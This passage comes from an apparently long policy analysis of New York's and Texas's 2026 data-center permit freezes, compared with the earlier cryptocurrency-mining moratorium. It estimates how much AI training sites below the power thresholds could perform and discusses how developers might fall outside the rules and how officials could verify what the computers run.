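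In October 2024 a residents' group sued the owner, MARA Holdings, for private nuisance. A nuisance claim does not depend on a decibel limit, because the court asks whether the noise substantially interferes with people's use of their homes. Earthjustice's *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA's Bitcoin Mine*, an account from the group's lawyers, says that the court refused to dismiss the case but that MARA then withheld basic information. The group asked the judge to order MARA to hand over its noise data and details of its equipment and noise-reduction efforts. It wants a permanent injunction requiring the mine to be quieter.

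The operator has the best evidence about noise because it knows which fans were running and when. A town or city with the power to regulate noise could address this in advance by requiring continuous monitoring at the property line and public access to the readings.

### Who could check what the computers are doing?

A meter shows how much electricity a site uses and when, but not what the computers do with it. Computers drawing 50 megawatts could be about 15,000 mining machines at 3.3 kilowatts each, or about 27,600 AI chips in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks at roughly 130 kilowatts per rack. The yearly electricity bill could be the same either way.

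A facility's pattern of electricity use offers some clues about what it is doing. A mine often shuts down when power prices spike, which a data center with customers online cannot easily do. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the site's demand can swing sharply when they all pause together, while demand from inference rises and falls with users' daily activity. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or run training and inference in the same building, so the pattern is poor evidence for a fine or a closure order.

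An inspector who recognizes mining machines can quickly tell what a mine is for. Inspecting the hardware in an AI data center proves much less, because the same GPUs can switch between training a model and answering users' questions within a day. To know which they are doing, an inspector would need the software logs and someone able to read them.

The company with the building permit may not know what the chips inside are running. TeraWulf leases computing space at Lake Mariner to Fluidstack, which sells computing to others. An official who questions TeraWulf could learn about the building and the lease, but Fluidstack or its customers would have the records of what ran on the chips.

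Several people could get inside a site or obtain its records, but for limited purposes:

| Who | Authority | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Building or fire inspector | Local codes, with the owner's consent or a warrant | Type of machines, wiring, cooling, generators |
| Electric utility | Service contract and tariff | Power use and connected equipment |
| State environmental agency | Air permit | Fuel, emissions, generator hours |
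| EIA | Federal power to question major energy users | Electricity use, cooling, server figures |
| Neighbors who sue | Court-ordered disclosure | Equipment and noise records |

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a warehouse owner who had refused a fire inspection, ruling that such inspections require consent or a warrant. Even with a warrant, an inspector checking for fire hazards has no reason to read a tenant's files.

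No official in the table appears to have routine authority to examine the computing itself. A town could try to gain that authority by making disclosure a condition of a permit, but few towns employ anyone who could check what companies disclosed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of their largest AI clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

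The Sanders bill's construction ban would be fairly easy to enforce, because a federal inspector would only have to see whether construction is under way and check the racks and cooling. The independent evaluators that Dario Amodei wants inside AI companies would come closer to checking the computing.

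## Would these restrictions hold for AI training facilities?

In the summer of 2026, New York and Texas froze approvals for large data centers, and both used electric load to decide which sites to cover. Officials can apply such a rule without knowing what the computers do, but for the same reason it covers sites that store files as well as sites that train AI models. A site just small enough to avoid New York's freeze could do as much computing in under two months as Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. The freezes affect the largest projects more, and those take years to build and are hard to hide.

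### Executive Order 62 beside the mining law

Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14, 2026 follows the basic design of the 2022 mining moratorium, in which the Department of Environmental Conservation withholds permits while the state studies the industry. The legislature's data center bill, which Hochul has not signed, follows the same design but differs in its details.

| | 2022 mining law | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill (unsigned) |
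|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Proof-of-work mines at plants burning carbon-based fuel | Data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more | New data centers with peak demand of 20 megawatts or more |
| Approvals withheld | Air permits | Discretionary state environmental approvals | All new approvals from the department, including registrations |
| End | After two years | When the state finishes its impact study | After one year |
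| Main exclusions | Mines on grid power or hydropower | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Research sites that public institutions own or control |
| Pending applications | Exempt | On hold unless already complete | On hold unless construction has begun |
| Existing sites | Could renew if mining used no more power | Exempt unless they expand | Can renew or modify their permits |
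| Local approvals | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The order covers far more than the mining law did, because it applies regardless of where a site gets its electricity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the approvals that may stall include wetlands, water and stormwater permits as well as air permits.

Most of the projects waiting in New York are probably big enough to be covered. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* counts 48 large requests for grid connections at the end of 2025, totaling about 12,000 megawatts, or about 250 megawatts each on average. That is up from six requests totaling 1,045 megawatts in 2022. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 of the 12,000 megawatts joined the queue in 2025.

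Filing early protected Greenidge Generation from the mining law, but it does not by itself exempt a developer from the order. The department also holds applications that it received before July 14, unless it had already declared them complete.

The Department of Public Service, the staff arm of the state's utility regulator, is writing the impact study this time. It has firm dates for related work on how large users connect to the grid, with a technical conference due by December 31, 2026, and a white paper by February 12, 2027. The study itself has no due date, so the pause still has no fixed end.

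### How a developer could stay outside the order

The simplest way to avoid the order is to build a smaller facility. Davis Polk suggested that clients with early-stage projects consider restructuring them below 50 megawatts. The order counts buildings on the same or adjoining sites together, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one campus into two 49-megawatt halves. Two 49-megawatt sites in different towns, however, would not be covered.

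Davis Polk also suggested checking whether an exclusion applies. AI companies would probably be most interested in the one for sites used primarily for research, such as quantum computing or biomedical work. A company that uses most of its chips for experiments could argue that its site qualifies, though Lansing's zoning board rejected a similar claim from TeraWulf. The order also exempts Empire AI, a group of New York universities and research institutions that share an AI computing center, so it does not limit the scale at which Empire AI can train models.

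A company that only trains its own models could also dispute the definition of a data center. According to Davis Polk, the definition covers equipment that provides "data storage, cloud computing, and/or content delivery" around the clock. Training is none of these in the usual sense. The state could answer that training requires storing a great deal of data, and it would probably win, but a developer with a large project might think the argument worth making.

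A developer might also avoid needing a discretionary permit. The order still allows ministerial approvals, such as registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for discharges to water. A site that buys its power from the grid, uses town water and sewers, and stays off wetlands may need little else from the state. Davis Wright Tremaine expects whether a project needs a discretionary permit to become one of the most important questions for developers with projects under way. But a site of several hundred megawatts usually has many backup diesel generators, which may emit too much to qualify for a registration.

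Towns can also keep approving projects during the pause, so a developer can spend the year on zoning and site plans, then apply for state permits when the pause ends. The pause therefore delays the project by less than a year.

### The bill on its way to Hochul

The legislature's bill would close several of these gaps. It is often called S10642, its Senate number, but the Senate substituted the Assembly version, A11560, on the day it passed, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. In July, Hochul signed the order, not this bill. Her staff said she chose an order for speed and was still working with legislators, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

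In early September, the bill led the list of those awaiting Governor Hochul (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). On December 2 its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, was still rallying support for it. Once Hochul receives the bill, she can sign it, veto it, or sign it on condition that the legislature amends it. Gonzalez said during the debate that she expected amendments (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*).

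The bill's threshold is 20 megawatts, and its definition of a data center includes any site that does computing or data processing, which covers AI training. Private companies could not use the research exclusion. *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Hirschfeld, 2026) lists registrations and certificates among the approvals that the department could not issue.

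But the bill would repeat the mining law's worst flaw. Its pause lasts 12 months, while the department has 18 months to finish the impact report. The department missed its deadline for the mining report by years. Even if it met this one, permits would resume six months before legislators could read the findings. Anna Kelles's 2025 bill on mining would have avoided this by tying the pause to the study. If Hochul signed the new bill and kept her order, the order could cover the gap for sites of 50 megawatts or more.

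The bill is also more lenient toward existing data centers, since it lets them modify their permits during the pause, whereas the order puts applications for expansions on hold.

The permanent parts of the bill may matter more than the pause. According to Kelles's summary (New York State Assembly, 2026), data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get about a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, and at least 90% by 2040. If TeraWulf's project in Lansing ran at 300 megawatts all year, it would need about 2.4 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2040, as much as 220,000 average American homes use.

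Greenberg Traurig noted that the bill leaves unclear whether companies could meet the target with renewable energy credits, certificates for clean power that someone else generated. If they could, they might buy credits from old dams. Missoula County closed this loophole for miners by requiring new renewable power.

### Texas holds back the last approval

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit the data centers seeking grid connections and to let none proceed until they had finished the audit. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he wrote, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*.

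ERCOT (2026) told regulators on August 20 that its freeze on approvals covers only data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts can still connect through their local utilities, but developers must answer questions about the sites' effect on the community. ERCOT knew of 157 such sites in April, totaling about 8,766 megawatts.

The freeze first affected 17 large sites, mostly data centers, that had passed every other check and were waiting only for permission to switch on. Together they would eventually draw 6,608 megawatts. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the audit covers another 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of about 200,000 megawatts. ERCOT planned to file its report on December 10 and bring it to the regulator's meeting on December 17.

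Some delay will continue after the audit ends. A senior ERCOT official told regulators that the grid operator would miss the April 9, 2027 date it had promised for finishing a study of how the grid would handle these projects, according to Utility Dive.

The audit may help serious AI developers. Requests to connect to the Texas grid total about 474,000 megawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Experts think many of these requests are speculative or duplicates. If ERCOT removes those, the remaining projects will have less competition for the same power lines. A developer with a signed customer and equipment on order might accept a four-month delay in exchange.

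Converting a Texas mine into an AI data center does not avoid the freeze, because the freeze covers both. A smaller site can avoid it, and so can one that never connects to the grid. ERCOT has noted that a "truly islanded" facility would generally fall outside its process. Such a site needs its own power plant and backup generation, which is expensive, but AI developers have more money to spend on this than miners had.

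Texas has also created a grid connection option for large customers who agree to let ERCOT cut their power when local lines are overloaded. This suits training better than inference because a company can pause training. If the option becomes popular, Texas will have made training sites easier to connect than inference sites.

### What 50 megawatts can train

AI developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Whether a 50-megawatt rule limits training therefore depends on how long a 50-megawatt site needs to perform that many operations.

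A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 1.4 with a tenth added for cooling. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most often used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes that 40% of the peak is useful work, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

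- 50 megawatts divided by 1.4 kilowatts gives about 35,700 chips.
- Together they perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
- They reach 10²⁶ operations in about 7 million seconds, or 81 days.

Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks draw about 130 kilowatts each, or about 2 kilowatts a chip with the same allowance for cooling. Each chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of peak it performs 10¹⁵. A 50-megawatt site can power 25,000 of these chips, which reach 10²⁶ operations in 46 days. A site of the same size that lost a third of its power to cooling and other overhead could power fewer chips and would take about 63 days.

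| Threshold | Rule | Time for a site at the threshold to perform 10²⁶ operations on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 75 megawatts | Texas freeze | 31 days |
| 50 megawatts | New York's order | 46 days |
| 20 megawatts | New York's bill | 116 days |
| 300 kilowatts | Plattsburgh's draft law | 21 years |

A run of that size is enough for a leading model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A company could complete such a run in about seven weeks at a 49-megawatt site, which New York's order does not cover, or in about four months at 20 megawatts, the bill's threshold.

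The 40% figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the time that long runs lose to hardware failures. It also leaves out the many experiments a company runs before it settles on a model's design. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with only 49 megawatts could match this year's training runs but would have little capacity left for the experiments needed to improve on them next year. It also could not do larger runs, since performing 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 260 megawatts of Blackwell chips.

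Efficiency gains would weaken a megawatt limit on AI training more than they would have weakened one on mining. Mining hardware became much more efficient between 2016 and 2022, but a megawatt limit would have worked as well in 2022 as in 2016, because people objected to the electricity use itself. Someone worried about what an AI model can do cares about the result of the computing. In the example above, moving from H100 to Blackwell chips cut the time for the same run from 81 days to 46 without using more power. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. A threshold strict enough for this year's chips and methods will therefore be looser next year unless officials keep lowering it.

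Biden's order avoided part of this problem by setting its reporting threshold for clusters at a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second instead of an electric load. Reaching that speed took 100,000 H100 chips, drawing about 140 megawatts, but only 40,000 Blackwell chips, drawing about 80. As chips improve, a limit on computing capacity covers sites that draw less and less power, but officials could not check compliance from a utility's meter.

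### Splitting a training run between sites

If 50 megawatts is too little, a developer can try to use several small sites together. Whether this works depends on how often the sites need to communicate.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. Each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the parameters should change, and then the chips combine their results before starting the next batch. Chips in the same building combine results over very fast links, while chips in different towns have to use long-distance fiber.

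Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the update to each parameter takes two bytes. Two sites that combine their results must each send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries a trillion bits a second, this takes 16 seconds. If each batch takes 20 seconds of computing, exchanging results after every batch nearly doubles the length of the run, unless the developer can overlap the exchange with the computing. If the sites exchange results only once every hundred batches, they lose less than 1% of their time, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

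Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes full-scale training with frequent communication between sites. Google trained the largest model across several data centers, synchronized over its own network. There is less evidence for training with only occasional communication. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports training language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with equally good results. The largest model had only 400 million parameters, so the paper did not show that the method would work on a model thousands of times bigger.

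A company could therefore avoid the order by building two 49-megawatt sites in different New York towns, and use them together to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. But it would need two pieces of land, two grid connections and two sets of local approvals, in a state where towns are already passing their own bans. Building one large site in another state would probably be easier.

Splitting a training run among smaller sites would be more attractive under a national rule, because developers could not avoid the rule by moving to another state. Five 19-megawatt sites would each fall below the 20-megawatt test in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and could also do the same run in about 24 days. Inspectors would have to rely on the bill's second test, which covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale." To apply it, they would need to know that the five sites were working on one model,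 which they could not learn from the building permits.

Texas already collects something close to this information. To find duplicate requests, ERCOT requires developers to disclose substantially similar requests they have made for other sites. It also collects ownership documents from some of them. A rule that added up all the megawatts under one owner could use similar documents, but a company that rents space in several other firms' buildings would not appear in those documents.

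### Training in another state

A company can relocate training more easily than most other computing because no user is waiting for a reply. The finished model is also easy to move. At two bytes a parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company could train it in Kentucky and run it in New York the next day.

Whether a state moratorium still works when projects relocate depends on its purpose. When a project leaves New York, the state loses the jobs but still avoids the load on its grid and the noise in its towns. But if the purpose is to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, moving the training achieves nothing, because the model poses the same risk to New Yorkers wherever a company trains it. Similarly, carbon dioxide from cryptocurrency mines that left the state still contributed to climate change in New York.

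New York is also a small part of the market, with about 12,000 megawatts in its queue compared with 474,000 in Texas, though speculation inflates both figures. Even a permanent ban in New York would remove only a small share of the places where a developer could build. The Texas freeze affects far more computing. If the 17 sites that were ready to switch on reached full load with Blackwell chips and were used only for training, they could together perform 10²⁶ operations about every eight and a half hours.

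The two freezes overlapped from August, so for a few months a developer refused in one state could not go straight to the other with a site of 75 megawatts or more. The overlap did not require any agreement between the states, whose governors belong to different parties and gave different reasons for their freezes.

An AI developer could also build abroad, as the large cloud companies did when Singapore paused new data centers. American export controls limit which countries can receive the best chips, so the developer would have fewer destinations than China's miners had in 2021. It could still build in allied countries with spare power, unless Congress adopted something like the export ban in the Sanders bill.

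### Existing data centers

None of the new moratoria stops an operating data center from training models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on Blackwell chips would use about 56,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.03% of the 192 million that American data centers used in 2024. A company with access to existing sites would need only a small part of them for such a run.

An owner can also replace old chips with new ones. This is unlikely to need a new state environmental permit if the building and its power connection stay the same. A 50-megawatt hall that switched from H100 to Blackwell chips would do about three-quarters more computing. Similarly, the moratoria in Plattsburgh and North Tonawanda stopped cryptocurrency mines from growing but did not control the efficiency of the machines inside them.

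A pause on construction still affects existing sites, because if demand for AI keeps growing and supply cannot, companies will bid up the rent on existing chips. Training a model will then mean giving up more revenue from other uses of the same chips. The largest developers can pay the higher rent or already own their computers, so the increase would hurt universities and small companies more. The owners of large AI data centers could therefore gain from a national halt to building, as Coinmint did from Plattsburgh's ban.

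A government that wanted to slow training at existing sites would need a different kind of rule, such as the limits on training and internal use that Dario Amodei has proposed for AI companies.

### Bigger, richer and slower than mines

AI developers would be harder than cryptocurrency miners to restrict through electricity prices or defeat in court because they can afford much more. Doubling the price of electricity could bankrupt a mine but would add only about 8% to the yearly cost of an AI data center, and a developer with a billion-dollar site can pay lawyers for years.

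AI sites are also much easier to find and delay than cryptocurrency mines. The 17 finished projects in Texas average about 390 megawatts, while the mines whose capacity federal analysts could establish in 2024 averaged about 100. AI data centers also take years to build, and developers have to order some of the electrical equipment 18 months or more ahead. Unlike a miner, a developer caught by a freeze halfway through construction cannot quickly move the money it has invested.

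A freeze is especially expensive once the hardware is in place. On the assumptions behind that 8% figure, the chips and servers in a 50-megawatt AI site lose $132 million in value a year whether or not they run. A freeze lasting the 136 days between Abbott's letter and the regulator's December meeting would cost the owner about $49 million. A mine of the same size might lose about $7 million in revenue in that time.

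Officials can also use the size of the sites to make companies answer questions. Most data center operators in Texas had ignored state agencies' earlier requests to report their water use, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT's audit is harder to ignore than those requests or the short-lived federal survey of miners, because ERCOT will disqualify any large project in its study that does not respond. ERCOT can ask for land deeds, purchase orders, bank statements and contracts, and it can inspect some sites.

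The questions cover water, tax breaks, cooling, ownership and whether the project is real. ERCOT comes closest to asking about training when it requires some developers to confirm who the final customer for the electricity will be, which it may check against a binding contract. That could put an AI company's name on file if the company leases the site, but if the tenant is a firm that rents out chips by the hour, its name would reveal little about whether the site is used for training.

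A state could add a question about training to the same form. The state would have the most leverage before the site starts operating, when a refusal keeps expensive chips idle. After that, it would have to threaten to disconnect a running data center to get an answer.
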